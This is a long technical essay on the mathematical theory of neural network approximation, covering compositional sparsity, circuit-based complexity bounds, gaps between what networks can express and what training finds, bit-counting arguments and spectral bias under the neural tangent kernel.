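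The plan of this function is a binary tree with seven parts. A deep network can follow the same plan, with one block of neurons for each part. A block only has to approximate a function of two inputs, and if that function has smoothness r, the classical rate gives a cost of about ε^(−2/r). A tree over d inputs has d − 1 parts, so the deep network needs about

(d − 1)·ε^(−2/r)

units, against ε^(−d/r) for a shallow network that makes no use of the tree. With d = 8, r = 2 and ε = 0.1, these come to 70 and 10,000. With 16 inputs they come to 150 and 100 million.

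*Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (Poggio and Fraser, 2024) states the result for any plan without loops. If part v takes d_v inputs and has smoothness s_v, a deep network with the same plan needs a size on the order of the sum of ε^(−d_v/s_v) over all parts to reach error ε. The total number of inputs d affects this size only through the number of parts.

These figures ignore constants, which can be large in a composition because later parts amplify the errors of earlier ones. Suppose every block in the example is accurate to within δ. If a change in one input of a part never produces a larger change in its output, the seven errors add up to at most 7δ. A total error of 0.1 then requires δ = 0.1/7, and the deep network's figure rises from 70 to 490. If each part can magnify changes tenfold, errors in the bottom row can grow a hundredfold by the time they reach the output. The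 total error can then reach 421δ, and the figure rises to about 29,000. This doesn't reverse the comparison, because the shallow network's figure also omits a constant, which grows with the derivatives of the target. But the size of the deep network depends on how much the parts amplify errors as well as on how many parts there are. In a chain of ten tents, each of which doubles a change, a small error at the start can grow by a factor of 1,024.

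Some tree-shaped targets are easy for a shallow network. A smooth function of the sum x₁ + … + x₈ is a tree of additions with one more step at the top, but it varies in only one direction, so one hidden layer can approximate it with as few hidden units as a function of one variable. The figure of 10,000 comes from a theorem about all functions of eight inputs with two bounded derivatives, and the hardest of these need not be trees. Showing that depth is necessary therefore requires particular trees that are hard for shallow networks to approximate. Eldan and Shamir's target is hard in this way, and it is a tree because a network can add up the squares two at a time.

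The theorem also assumes that the network has the same plan as the target. Convolutional networks, the standard design for images before transformers, have part of a plan built in, because each neuron in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small patch of the previous layer. These networks also use the same weights for every patch, but Poggio and Fraser stress that their argument depends on the small patches, not on the shared weights.

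The patches may also help with generalization. Poggio and Fraser cite a bound on the gap between the error on the training examples and the error on new ones. If each neuron in a layer of n neurons has only k incoming connections, the layer's contribution to the bound is multiplied by √(k/n). For patches of nine inputs in a layer of 1,024, this factor is less than a tenth. A small gap is useful only if the restricted network can still approximate the target, which depends on the match between the two plans.

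For text, nobody knows in advance how the function is built from small parts. Poggio and Fraser conjecture that transformers learn this structure through attention, which gives some earlier words more weight than others. For example, the next word after "The red apple fell from the" depends mostly on "apple", "fell" and "from", and attention can reduce a long list of inputs to those few.

### The claim about all efficient computation

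Poggio and Fraser claim that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, not just specially designed ones. A function of d inputs is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can produce its output in a number of steps polynomial in d. They call the function compositionally sparse if it can be built from parts whose number is at most polynomial in d, each with at most some fixed number of inputs. These polynomial limits only make sense for a family of functions with more and more inputs, such as detecting a car in pictures of every size.

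Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that any theory of deep learning must include compositional sparsity, give a proof in a few steps:

1. Suppose that a Turing machine computes the function in T steps, where T is polynomial in the number of input bits.

2. A circuit of logic gates can reproduce the whole run, with on the order of T log T gates. A million steps correspond to about 20 million gates, apart from a constant factor.

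3. Some gates may have many inputs. A tree of k − 1 gates with two inputs each can replace a gate with k inputs, so that an AND of 12 bits becomes 11 ANDs of two. The number of gates remains polynomial.

4. The wiring has no loops and each gate is a function of two inputs. The circuit is therefore a plan of the kind that the definition requires.

Danhofer and colleagues combine this with the rate for sparse compositions and conclude that a deep network of polynomial size can approximate any efficiently computable function, whether its inputs are bits or real numbers.

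The conclusion holds for bits. ReLU(x + y − 1) equals x AND y when x and y are 0 or 1, and 1 − x is NOT x, so a network can copy the circuit without error. Real inputs are harder. Poggio and Fraser assume that the target is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, but the rate for compositions also requires smooth parts. The proof by way of circuits first writes the inputs as bits, and the bits of a real number are not continuous functions of it. The first binary digit of x, for example, changes from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. A circuit may therefore compute even f(x) = x from discontinuous parts. Danhofer and colleagues do not discuss the smoothness of the parts, so their proof does not establish the conclusion for real inputs, though a different proof might.

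Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, avoid this difficulty by restricting inputs and outputs to numbers that a digital computer can store. These numbers have gaps between them, so a steep ReLU ramp can make its jump inside a gap, where no input falls. They replace each gate of a circuit with a small ReLU network that computes it exactly. The resulting network has about as many neurons as the circuit has gates, and roughly the same wiring. So on a digital computer, any function with a small circuit of suitable gates also has a small network, even if neither the gates nor the function is smooth.

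### Whether this explains a particular success

The claim improves on universal approximation because it limits the network's size to a polynomial in the number of inputs. Most functions of d bits have no circuit of polynomial size, since there are far more functions than small circuits. If the tasks given to networks are efficiently computable, the claim explains why the networks don't need to be exponentially large. That condition is plausible for tasks such as recognising faces, which brains do in a fraction of a second.

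It is much less clear that the claim explains why a network succeeds at a particular task. Ciphers are also efficiently computable, and therefore compositionally sparse. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are functions with polynomial-size circuits that no efficient method can learn from examples. Faces and ciphers share the property of compositional sparsity, so it cannot explain why networks learn to recognise faces but not to break ciphers. Danhofer and colleagues accept this, and write that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning.

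The explanation is also partly circular. Poggio and Fraser conclude that, for Lipschitz functions, compositional sparsity is equivalent to efficient computability. Saying that networks succeed because their targets are compositionally sparse therefore amounts to saying that they succeed because their targets are efficiently computable. But a trained network of practical size is itself an efficient computation, so whenever one succeeds, its target must be efficiently computable, at least up to the network's error. Since efficient computability can be inferred from the network's success, it does little to explain that success.

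The claim also doesn't predict network size, because networks of very different sizes all count as polynomial. With d = 784 inputs, a network with d² parameters has about 600,000, and one with d^10 has nearly 10^29. For a single function with a fixed number of inputs, the definition excludes nothing, because one can count the whole function as its only part.

A particular plan would explain far more. If we knew the parts of a target, how many inputs each takes and how strongly each magnifies errors, the theorem would give a network size, up to constants, that experiments could contradict. One obstacle is that a target rarely has only one plan. To add eight numbers, we can add them in pairs and keep pairing the sums until one remains, or we can keep a running total. Both methods use seven additions, but the first takes three layers and the second takes seven. Danhofer and colleagues list which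 plan a trained network uses, and why, among the open problems.

Their most specific proposal concerns chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They conjecture that writing out the steps breaks a task into parts that each depend on few inputs and are easy to learn separately. Ordinary text often contains intermediate results too, and may teach the parts in the same way. Unlike the general claim, this conjecture implies that a network should learn a task more easily from training data with worked steps than from data with only questions and answers.

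Evidence that a network computes in steps internally comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the researchers traced the computation through an internal representation of Texas. This is good evidence for an intermediate step on that question, but it does not show how many inputs each step uses or how much smaller the steps make the network, which are the quantities in the theorem.

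Danhofer and colleagues discuss two other possible explanations. The data may lie near a surface with few dimensions inside the space of all possible inputs, or the target may depend on only a few directions in that space, so that it has the form f(x) = g(Lx), where L reduces d inputs to a handful. Either property would lower the number of parameters without a long chain of parts, although the map that finds the right coordinates on a curved surface may itself be complicated. They note that the explanations may be complementary. We can't tell from the success of deep networks which of them holds for a given task.

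### Measuring difficulty by circuits

The theorem on compositions assumes only that each part is smooth, so its bound has to cover the worst smooth function. The bound can be much lower if the parts are known operations, such as additions or square roots. In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the difficulty of a target by a circuit that computes it to within ε, using gates that work on real numbers. The shortest list of permitted gates contains constants, addition and multiplication. Longer lists add absolute values and maxima, then powers and roots, then reciprocals.

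Their main theorem turns such a circuit into a network with error at most 2ε. For circuits of additions and multiplications, the network's depth is proportional to the circuit's depth, and its number of parameters is at most proportional to the circuit's depth times a width that also counts the circuit's connections. The network's size depends on ε only if the circuit has to grow as ε shrinks. The theorem covers a wide range of architectures, including transformers, as long as at least one of their nonlinear functions is not piecewise linear. It also excludes functions that oscillate forever.

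Leshno and his co-authors showed that a network with a single hidden layer is universal only if its activation function is not a polynomial. Kratsios and colleagues find that when depth is unrestricted, any activation function that their result does not exclude will work unless it is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Even σ(t) = t² is enough. One layer of squares gives only polynomials of degree two, but squaring those gives degree four, then eight, so the degree can grow without limit as layers are added.

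Kratsios and colleagues motivate their measure by comparing √x with a typical Brownian path, the jagged graph of a particle in random motion. The two are nearly alike by one standard measure of smoothness, because neither changes by much more than a multiple of √t over a short distance t. They write that classical theory therefore predicts on the order of ε^(−2) neurons for both, while their own theorem gives ε^(−1) for the square root.

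Classical approximation theory can distinguish the square root from the Brownian path without reference to circuits, because it also covers approximation with freely placed pieces. The square root is steep only near zero, so straight pieces can be short there and long elsewhere. With N pieces whose endpoints are (j/N)⁴ for j = 0, 1, …, N, a direct calculation gives an error below 1/(2N²). Hence 71 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer reach an accuracy of 0.0001, whereas equally spaced pieces would require more than six million. The example still shows that a single number for smoothness is a poor guide to how hard a function is to approximate.

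Shortest paths make a stronger case. Take k towns with a road length for each pair, and ask for the shortest distance between every two towns. This is a function of k(k − 1)/2 inputs, or 45 for ten towns. It is Lipschitz but has corners, and knowing only this much, one gets a bound of order ε^(−ck²) on the size of the network, for some constant c. But there is a simple algorithm. Go through the towns one at a time, and for every pair check whether a detour through the current town is shorter:

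D(i, j) ← min( D(i, j), D(i, v) + D(v, j) )

Ten towns take about a thousand such updates. ReLU networks compute a minimum exactly, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), so Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) obtain networks whose size grows like k³. In the 2026 theorem, which does not use ReLU, the size grows like log(1/ε) for a fixed number of towns. However, its general bound for circuits with maxima also contains a factor exponential in the circuit's depth, and here the depth grows with k. Minima are easy for ReLU networks and products are easy for networks with smooth activation functions, so a target's difficulty depends partly on how well the network's operations suit the algorithm.

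In the shortest-path example, the explanation is very specific. We know the parts and their wiring, and the size of the network follows. But this depends on already having an algorithm. Without one, the 2025 paper falls back on the lookup table, a network with a separate spike for every possible input and with output weights equal to the target's values. With ten inputs of eight bits each, this takes about 10^24 spikes.

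Nobody has written an algorithm that recognises dogs in photographs as well as a trained network does. If the trained network itself were used as the circuit, the theorem would only confirm that a network of about that size exists. The theorem also gives no lower bound, so a target may need only a small network even if an algorithm for it needs many gates. Kratsios and colleagues point out that their bounds also ignore the precision of the weights and the training time. They conclude that the power to approximate is a baseline that nearly all architectures meet, and that researchers should compare architectures by other properties, such as symmetry and how well they train.

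### Training as a search for programs

Some researchers who study the insides of trained networks draw a bolder conclusion from these results. They suggest that deep learning works because training is, in effect, a search for short programs that account for the data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described the ideal form of such a search, which considers every program that would produce the observations and gives shorter ones more influence on the prediction. No computer can carry this out in full. The researchers hypothesize that training arrives at similar solutions, even though it only makes small adjustments to continuous weights.

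A program in this sense is a composition of simple operations that each take few inputs, so the hypothesis uses the same idea of structure as compositional sparsity. The argument for the hypothesis relies on three groups of theorems. Lower bounds such as the one from 1989 imply that real targets have some special structure. Depth separations suggest, as in Hoogland's essay, that this structure is a sequence of steps, though most of the targets used in those theorems are artificial. The translation of circuits into networks shows that a network of reasonable size can compute a target that has an efficient program.

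None of these theorems is about trained networks, so for those the hypothesis depends on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm that a trained network's weights carry out. One of the clearest examples is a small transformer trained to add numbers in clock arithmetic. A more realistic example is InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on more than a million labelled photographs to sort images into a thousand categories.

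In a 2020 analysis of InceptionV1, Chris Olah and colleagues studied what a neuron responds to by collecting images that activate it strongly, or generating such images by optimization. They then examined the weights that connect neurons in one layer to neurons in the next. Early neurons respond to edges at particular angles, later ones to curves and textures, and still later ones to wheels, windows or eyes. A neuron that responds to cars has strong connections from detectors of windows, car bodies and wheels, arranged in the positions where a car would have them. A neuron for dog heads draws on detectors of eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Many categories share the same early detectors.

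This resembles the tree of small functions quite closely, and it comes from a network that solves a real problem. Some of the resemblance is due to the design, because InceptionV1 is convolutional and its neurons would combine small patches into larger ones regardless of training. But within a patch, a neuron can use many different detectors in the previous layer, and training selected the ones for wheels and windows.

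The evidence does not cover the quantities in the theorem. Strong connections from a few detectors do not show that the weaker connections are unimportant. One could test this by removing all the weak connections, keeping only the plan the researchers describe, and measuring how much accuracy remains. If little accuracy remained, the plan would be a fair summary of the strongest influences on each neuron but not a decomposition into parts with few inputs.

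Supporters also cite an experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues. The same network that generalizes well on correctly labelled images can memorize the images when the labels are random. On the program hypothesis, training finds a short program that produces the correct labels, while random labels require a long list of cases. The result would fit equally well if training favoured functions with small Barron norms or functions that vary slowly, so it does not support the program hypothesis over these alternatives.

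The most obvious objection is that researchers have obtained clear results like these for only a few networks, and that the inside of a typical network looks disorderly. Supporters cite a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simple microprocessor running video games. These methods did not reveal how the chip works, even though it was running programs. The experiment does show that a method can miss structure that is there. But if clear structure counts as evidence for the hypothesis and disorder does not count as evidence against it, examining networks can only confirm it.

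Another difficulty is that nobody has defined what it means for a list of continuous weights to contain a program. The function that the network computes does not determine the program, because a lookup table and a clever algorithm may give the same outputs on every possible input. Dividing the space of weights into regions, one for each program, does not obviously work either. One can gradually change a network that carries out one algorithm into a network that carries out another, and its behaviour also changes gradually, with no clear point at which the program changes. Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge this problem, and some hope eventually to find a definition in the geometry of the weight space.

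The objection from cryptography seems the most serious. If the assumption behind the 1986 result is correct, no efficient method, including training, can find short programs from examples in general. At most, training can search efficiently within some restricted class of programs. The hypothesis would need to describe that class to explain anything about a particular network. Program length alone can't describe it, because ciphers have short programs too.

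## Good networks that exist but that training does not find

Training also falls short on functions that nobody designed to be difficult, so the problem is not limited to ciphers, which cryptographers design to resist learning.

### Four correct digits

Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained fully connected ReLU networks of many widths and depths on standard test functions from numerical analysis. Some were smooth, others consisted of smooth or constant pieces, and the number of input variables varied. For each function, they drew points at random from a cube, evaluated the function there, and minimised the network's squared error at those points with Adam, a variant of gradient descent. The smooth functions should have been the easy ones, because strong theorems guarantee that accurate networks exist for them.

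The trained networks rarely got past four correct digits, even on extremely smooth functions and in arithmetic accurate to about sixteen. Adcock and Dexter compared them with compressed sensing, an older method, used here to write the target function as a sum of many polynomials with unknown coefficients. The samples alone do not determine the coefficients, so the method picks those with the smallest weighted sum of absolute values, which favours sums with few large terms. It reliably reached six or seven correct digits on the smooth functions.

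The networks were expressive enough. Adcock and Dexter prove that, for analytic functions (the smoothest kind), some combination of architecture and training procedure performs as well as compressed sensing with the same number of samples, up to constants. In this construction, the network imitates the polynomials, and training minimises a specially chosen loss function. Such a network is less flexible than an ordinary one because it does well only where polynomials do. Ordinary networks could approximate piecewise constant functions, which the polynomial method could not, although their accuracy was poor and fell as the number of inputs grew.

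Training could reduce the error on the samples to the limit of numerical precision while the network remained far less accurate elsewhere, and the widest and deepest networks overfitted badly. Compressed sensing shows that samples of this kind contain enough information to do better if one assumes the target is smooth. Standard training does not explicitly assume this, and it produced a different function that also fitted the data.

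These experiments used only ReLU neurons, layers of equal width and a squared-error loss, and Adcock and Dexter expected some variations to do better. In 2023 Yongji Wang and Ching-Yao Lai trained networks in stages, with each new network fitting the error left by the earlier ones. On some test problems they brought the error close to 10^(−16), the limit of double-precision arithmetic, so the four-digit limit applied to one way of training.

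### A spike between the samples

Some of the gap remains whatever the training method. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) considers all targets that ReLU networks approximate at a given rate, meaning that for every n, some network with at most n nonzero weights comes within n^(−α) of the target. When α is large, a network with few weights can approximate the target accurately. The paper then examines how accurately any method can recover such a target from its values at m points. The result covers every such method, including gradient descent.

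The proof of the lower bound uses a function that is zero except for a narrow spike that the samples miss. If the d-dimensional cube is divided into 2m equal cells, the m sample points leave at least m cells empty, and the spike can go in any of these. The samples are all zero whether the spike points up or down, so the method must give the same answer in both cases. In at least one case, its largest error is at least the height of the spike. Choosing the sample points at random does not help much, because they still miss a spike in a randomly chosen cell at least half the time.

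A network can produce the spike very cheaply. For each input, build a tent out of three neurons, as in the one-dimensional construction, and centre it on the chosen cell. Then add up the tents and apply one more neuron:

spike(x) = ReLU( tent₁(x₁) + … + tent_d(x_d) − (d − 1) )

At the centre of the cell, every tent equals 1, and so does the spike. If any input is outside the cell's range for that input, its tent is zero and the others add up to at most d − 1, so the spike is zero. However narrow the spike is, the network has 3d + 1 neurons and at most 9d + 2 nonzero weights (92 for ten inputs).

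Narrow tents are steep, however, and steepness requires large weights, many neurons or great depth. If these are limited, a narrower spike also has to be lower to stay in the class. Grohs and Voigtlaender work out the balance. The best possible guarantee on the largest error falls like m^(−p), apart from logarithmic factors, with

p = (1/d)·α/(γ + α)

where γ increases with the permitted depth and with how fast the weights may grow. For networks with two hidden layers and weights below a fixed bound, γ = 1. Take ten inputs and α = 1. Doubling the number of weights then halves the approximation error, but halving the error of the recovered function takes about a million times as many samples.

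However large α is, p stays below 1/d. Guaranteeing an error of ε everywhere therefore takes at least on the order of ε^(−d) samples, as it would for an arbitrary function of bounded slope. If depth is unlimited, no positive p is possible. Polynomials have no such gap, because those of degree n in d variables have about n^d coefficients, and about n^d samples are enough to reach the accuracy they allow. A low-degree polynomial that stays between −1 and 1 cannot have a very narrow spike that samples might miss.

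The spike also shows that compositional sparsity can keep a network small without keeping the data requirement small. The spike is a sum followed by a single ReLU, so it is a tree of small parts. If we make each tent half as high as it is wide, no part has a slope above 1. A deep network for trees of this kind needs about (d − 1)·ε^(−2) units, but recovering these trees to within ε everywhere still takes on the order of ε^(−d) samples.

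The result is much milder for average error, because a spike that fills one cell in 2m adds very little to it. For root-mean-square error, when α is large and depth may grow slowly, the best p is close to 1/2 for any number of inputs, so four times as many samples roughly halve the error. Grohs and Voigtlaender caution that this shows only that a suitable method exists, and it may be far too slow to run. They conclude that networks are a poor choice for high accuracy at every input if we know only that networks approximate the target well. This conclusion doesn't cover an engineer who can rule out spikes on physical grounds, because that engineer knows more about the target than the theorem assumes.

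### Weights that no algorithm can compute

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that an algorithm may be unable to compute an accurate and stable network that exists, even with unlimited data and computing time. They studied problems such as reconstructing an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. A network is stable here if small errors in the measurements cause only small errors in the image. For any whole number K above 2, there are problems of this kind for which such a network exists, but no algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can compute it correctly to K digits with a probability above 1/2. For the same problems, K − 1 digits are possible but may take arbitrarily many training examples, while K − 2 digits take only a few.

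A miniature problem shows how this can happen. Given positive numbers a and b and a measurement y, look for x₁ and x₂ with

a·x₁ + b·x₂ = y

and with |x₁| + |x₂| as small as possible. If a is larger than b, the answer is x₁ = y/a and x₂ = 0. If b is larger, the answer is x₁ = 0 and x₂ = y/b. For any fixed a and b, a tiny network turns y into the answer. To choose its weights, though, an algorithm has to know which of the two numbers is larger, and it can only read finitely many of their digits. As long as all the digits it has read agree, it must either go on reading, perhaps forever, or guess. A guess is right half the time, and a wrong one turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) when a, b and y are all close to 1.

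The two candidates in the miniature example are almost equally good. Their sums of absolute values differ only in a distant digit, so a user who just wants a small sum would accept either. The difficulty comes from requiring the exact minimiser. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen also describe conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks, and they construct such networks. Their theorem shows that a good network can exist even when no algorithm can compute it, but it does not imply that a given imaging problem is hopeless.

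### Fractals and the start of training

Neither theorem depends on how gradient descent works. Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz studied gradient descent in 2019, using fractal targets that deep networks express efficiently and shallow ones do not. The simplest example is the Cantor set. Removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds leaves 2^n pieces. The target is 1 on those pieces and 0 in the gaps. A deep network can fold the two outer thirds onto each other and stretch the result back to full length, using a few neurons per round, much as it does for the sawtooth. A network with one hidden layer needs a number of neurons proportional to 2^n.

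Whether training succeeds depends on where the examples lie. If most of the examples labelled 0 come from the first, largest gap, a few neurons can classify most examples correctly, and gradient descent can refine this rough solution. If nearly all of them come from the smallest gaps, the labels alternate between 0 and 1 on a very fine scale, while the output of a network with typical starting weights varies slowly. The contributions of the two labels to the gradient then nearly cancel. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient-based training is likely to fail in such cases, although a good deep network exists.

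Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that deep networks generally learn only what shallower networks can approximate to some extent. In 2021, with Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir, they proved a weaker version. It says that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a target efficiently only if some shallow network does at least slightly better than a trivial guess. The theorem does not show that gradient descent will succeed whenever such a shallow network exists.

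This result weakens the usual case for depth. The strongest separations between deep and shallow networks use targets that no small shallow network can approximate even roughly, and gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn these targets. If depth helps in practice, it must help on targets that a small shallow network can partly approximate.

### What parameter counts hide

Existence theorems can also flatter networks by the way they measure size. Most approximation rates count weights and ignore how many digits each weight needs. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, give an extreme example with three parameters:

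F(x) = θ₁·cos(θ₂·cos(⌊θ₃x⌋))

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With suitable values of θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃, this formula comes as close as desired to any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1.

The formula works as a lookup table. The number θ₃ divides the interval into cells on which ⌊θ₃x⌋ is constant. The values cos 0, cos 1, cos 2 and so on satisfy no linear relation with whole-number coefficients. By a theorem of Leopold Kronecker, some θ₂ therefore brings all the products θ₂·cos 0, θ₂·cos 1, … as near as desired to any chosen angles, up to full turns. The outer cosine converts these angles into heights, and θ₁ sets the scale. The digits of θ₂ encode the whole table. With ten possible heights per cell, ten cells allow 10^10 different tables, so θ₂ needs at least ten digits to specify one, and at least a million digits for a million cells.

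Networks of fixed size cannot reach arbitrary accuracy with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, because their output can oscillate only a limited number of times along a line, whatever the weights. A periodic activation function removes this limit, since larger weights fit more waves into the same interval. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (Li, Yang and Zhang, 2026) shows that such networks can match a smooth target's derivatives as well as its values. The fixed size can be large, though. For ten inputs and first derivatives, the paper's bound on the width is about 611 million.

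A companion question is how large the weights must become. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude*, use an activation function that is exponential for negative inputs and a triangular wave for positive ones. For targets of bounded slope, a network with six hidden layers and at most 8d + 27 nonzero parameters reaches any average error ε. With ten inputs this is at most 107 parameters. The largest weight T, however, satisfies

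log T ≈ ε^(−d)

up to a constant, and no fixed architecture can do better in the worst case, for any activation function that meets a mild continuity condition. If we ignore the constant, ten inputs and ε = 0.1 require a weight with about four billion digits. The lookup table had ten billion neurons for a similar task, and this network has moved the cost into the length of a number.

Li, Shen and colleagues also determine the best error when width and weight size vary together. At a fixed, sufficient depth, with width N and weights no larger than T, it is of order

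(N²·log(eNT))^(−1/d)

where e is the base of natural logarithms. A network of width N has on the order of N² weights, and the logarithm behaves like the number of digits that each one needs. The product is therefore roughly a count of all the digits in the network. One can spend them on more neurons or on longer weights, but the total has to grow in the same way.

Mao and Xu count bits directly. A method that stores m bits can produce at most 2^m different functions. To approximate every target in a class within ε, at least one of these functions must lie within ε of each target. The smallest possible ε is the metric entropy of the class. For smoothness r, with derivatives and errors measured on average, it falls like m^(−r/d). This lower bound applies to every method, including those that choose their parameters discontinuously, and polynomials come within a logarithmic factor of it.

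Very deep ReLU networks appear to beat the floor when one counts parameters, because their error can fall like N^(−2r/d) with N parameters. For four inputs, smoothness 2 and an error of 0.01, about 100 parameters are enough, ignoring constants. But the floor is about 10,000 bits, so the parameters must average at least 100 bits each. Mao and Xu estimate far more, 10,000 bits per parameter, because small errors in the weights can grow exponentially from layer to layer. They acknowledge that their bound on the weights may not be sharp and that a better construction could need fewer bits. Large networks in practice usually store a weight in 16 bits or fewer, so the doubled rate is unlikely to explain their success.

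Mao and Xu go further and attribute the dimension-free rate for Barron's class to the class itself. For ReLU, the class takes no more bits to describe than a class of functions of d inputs with (d + 3)/2 derivatives, which is about 51 derivatives when d = 100. This explains how such a rate is possible, but it does not make older methods as good as networks. Two classes that take equally many bits to describe can still contain different functions, and on Barron's class, methods with fixed features do far worse than a network that adapts its features.

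### Studying selection or constructing networks

One response to the gap is to study training instead of the best possible network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Jamie Simon and thirteen co-authors, treats expressivity as one of the field's earliest questions and describes a shift from the mathematics of what is possible to a science of what happens in practice. The authors propose a "learning mechanics" that describes how the weights change during training. They want it to predict average behaviour accurately, even if that means giving up rigorous worst-case bounds.

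Much of the evidence favours this approach. The negative theorems rely on hidden spikes, near ties and the finest details of fractals, and they do not establish how often real tasks contain anything similar. When a large network performs a task well, its success shows that the architecture can express a good solution, but not why training produces that solution rather than one of the many other functions that fit the same examples. Researchers can study this question experimentally because they can record every weight and gradient during training. However, it is hard to predict which function training selects without knowing what the target is like, and real data distributions have resisted simple description.

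Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2026), in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, draw nearly the opposite lesson. For squared error, the expected error on new data is the noise in the labels plus the mean squared distance between the model and the target. The noise is the same for every model, so the real goal is to approximate the target. In the usual procedure, approximation theory helps to choose a family of models, and optimization then looks for a model in that family with low error on the examples, which is only a stand-in for that goal.

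They therefore want approximation theory to play a larger part, including its constructive branch, which studies how to build a good approximation and bound its error. The work they review includes methods for data on an unknown curved surface that do not have to learn the surface's shape first. If a procedure builds the approximation and comes with an error bound, nobody has to hope that training will find good weights. The extra digits of accuracy that Adcock and Dexter obtained from compressed sensing show how much this can help. Their functions with jumps show the risk, since a construction works well only if its assumptions about the target hold.

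Mhaskar and colleagues have the better advice for building a solver for a well-understood equation, but a guarantee about a differently constructed network does little to explain one that gradient descent has already produced. That explanation has to start with why training selected that network. Approximation theory can still help here. The fractal results tie the success of training to how well a much simpler network can approximate the target, so the size of the best deep network may matter less than which rough approximations training can reach early.

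## Why networks fit slow variation before fast variation

When gradient descent fits a network to a target, the network usually fits the slowly varying parts long before the rapidly varying parts. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) gave this tendency its usual name, spectral bias, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observed it independently and called it the frequency principle in *Frequency Principle*.

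### Learning a sum of waves

Rahaman and colleagues built a target function from ten sine waves. The slowest completed 5 cycles between 0 and 1, the next 10, and so on up to 50. They trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on the target's values at 200 equally spaced points, for 80,000 steps. Every hundred steps, they split the network's output into waves and compared each wave's strength with its strength in the target. The waves appeared in order from slowest to fastest. In a second version, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave then accounted for a hundred times as much of the squared error as the slowest, but the waves still appeared in the same order.

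Xu and colleagues found the same order with a single hidden layer of 8,000 tanh neurons and the target sin x + sin 3x + sin 5x. They also tested networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A full Fourier transform over hundreds of pixels is infeasible, so for each image they used a weighted average of the labels of similar images as the slow part of the target, and the remainder as the fast part. In several networks, including the large convolutional network VGG16, the error in the slow part fell much faster than the error in the fast part.

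Frequency here is how quickly the output changes as the whole image changes. Xu and colleagues call this response frequency and distinguish it from image frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next.

Rahaman and colleagues also moved all the weights of a trained network together in 100 random directions and measured the average strength of each wave in the output. As the weights moved further, the fast waves weakened much sooner than the slow ones. They infer that fast waves depend on weights finely tuned to one another, and that the settings that produce them occupy a small part of the space of all weights.

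### Training with a fixed kernel

The order of learning has a simple explanation when the network is very wide. Suppose that a small training step reduces the error at one input x′. The step changes the weights, so it also changes the output at every other input x, by an amount proportional to

k(x, x′) = Σ_j (∂F(x)/∂θ_j)·(∂F(x′)/∂θ_j)

where the sum runs over all the parameters θ_j. This function k, averaged over random starting weights, is the neural tangent kernel. In an ordinary network it changes during training, because the derivatives depend on the weights. But in a very wide network each weight only has to move a little, and Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved in 2018 that the kernel stays fixed in the limit of infinite width.

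The kernel's values at all pairs of training examples form a matrix K. Some patterns of error across the examples have a special property, which is that multiplying them by K only rescales them by a number λ. These are the eigenvectors of K, and the numbers are its eigenvalues. Any error is a sum of such patterns, and with squared error and a small learning rate η, each shrinks on its own. After t steps, the fraction of a pattern that remains is

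exp(−ηλt)

If two patterns have λ = 1 and λ = 0.01, then at ηt = 5 about 0.7% of the error in the first remains, compared with about 95% of the error in the second. The error falls to 1% of its initial value at ηt = 4.6 for the first pattern and at ηt = 461 for the second. The network can express both patterns equally well, so an existence theorem would not show any difference between them.

This accounts for the order of learning if fast variation goes with small eigenvalues. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves a result of this kind for wide networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The reason is easiest to see for ReLU neurons with a single input. If the corners of the neurons are fixed at equal distances and training changes only the output weights, each weight sets how much the slope changes at one corner, so together the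 weights act as a second derivative. The second derivative of sin kx is −k² sin kx, so a wave of frequency k needs weights k² times as large as a wave of frequency 1 with the same height. This factor slows gradient descent twice. The error in the fast wave produces a gradient that is k² times weaker, and the resulting change in the weights has k² times less effect on the wave. The eigenvalue therefore falls like 1/k⁴, and the times needed to learn waves of frequency 1, 3 and 5 are in the ratio 1 : 81 : 625. If the corners can move as well, moving a corner adds a step to the output, and steps act as a first derivative, so the eigenvalue falls like 1/k² and the ratio becomes 1 : 9 : 25.

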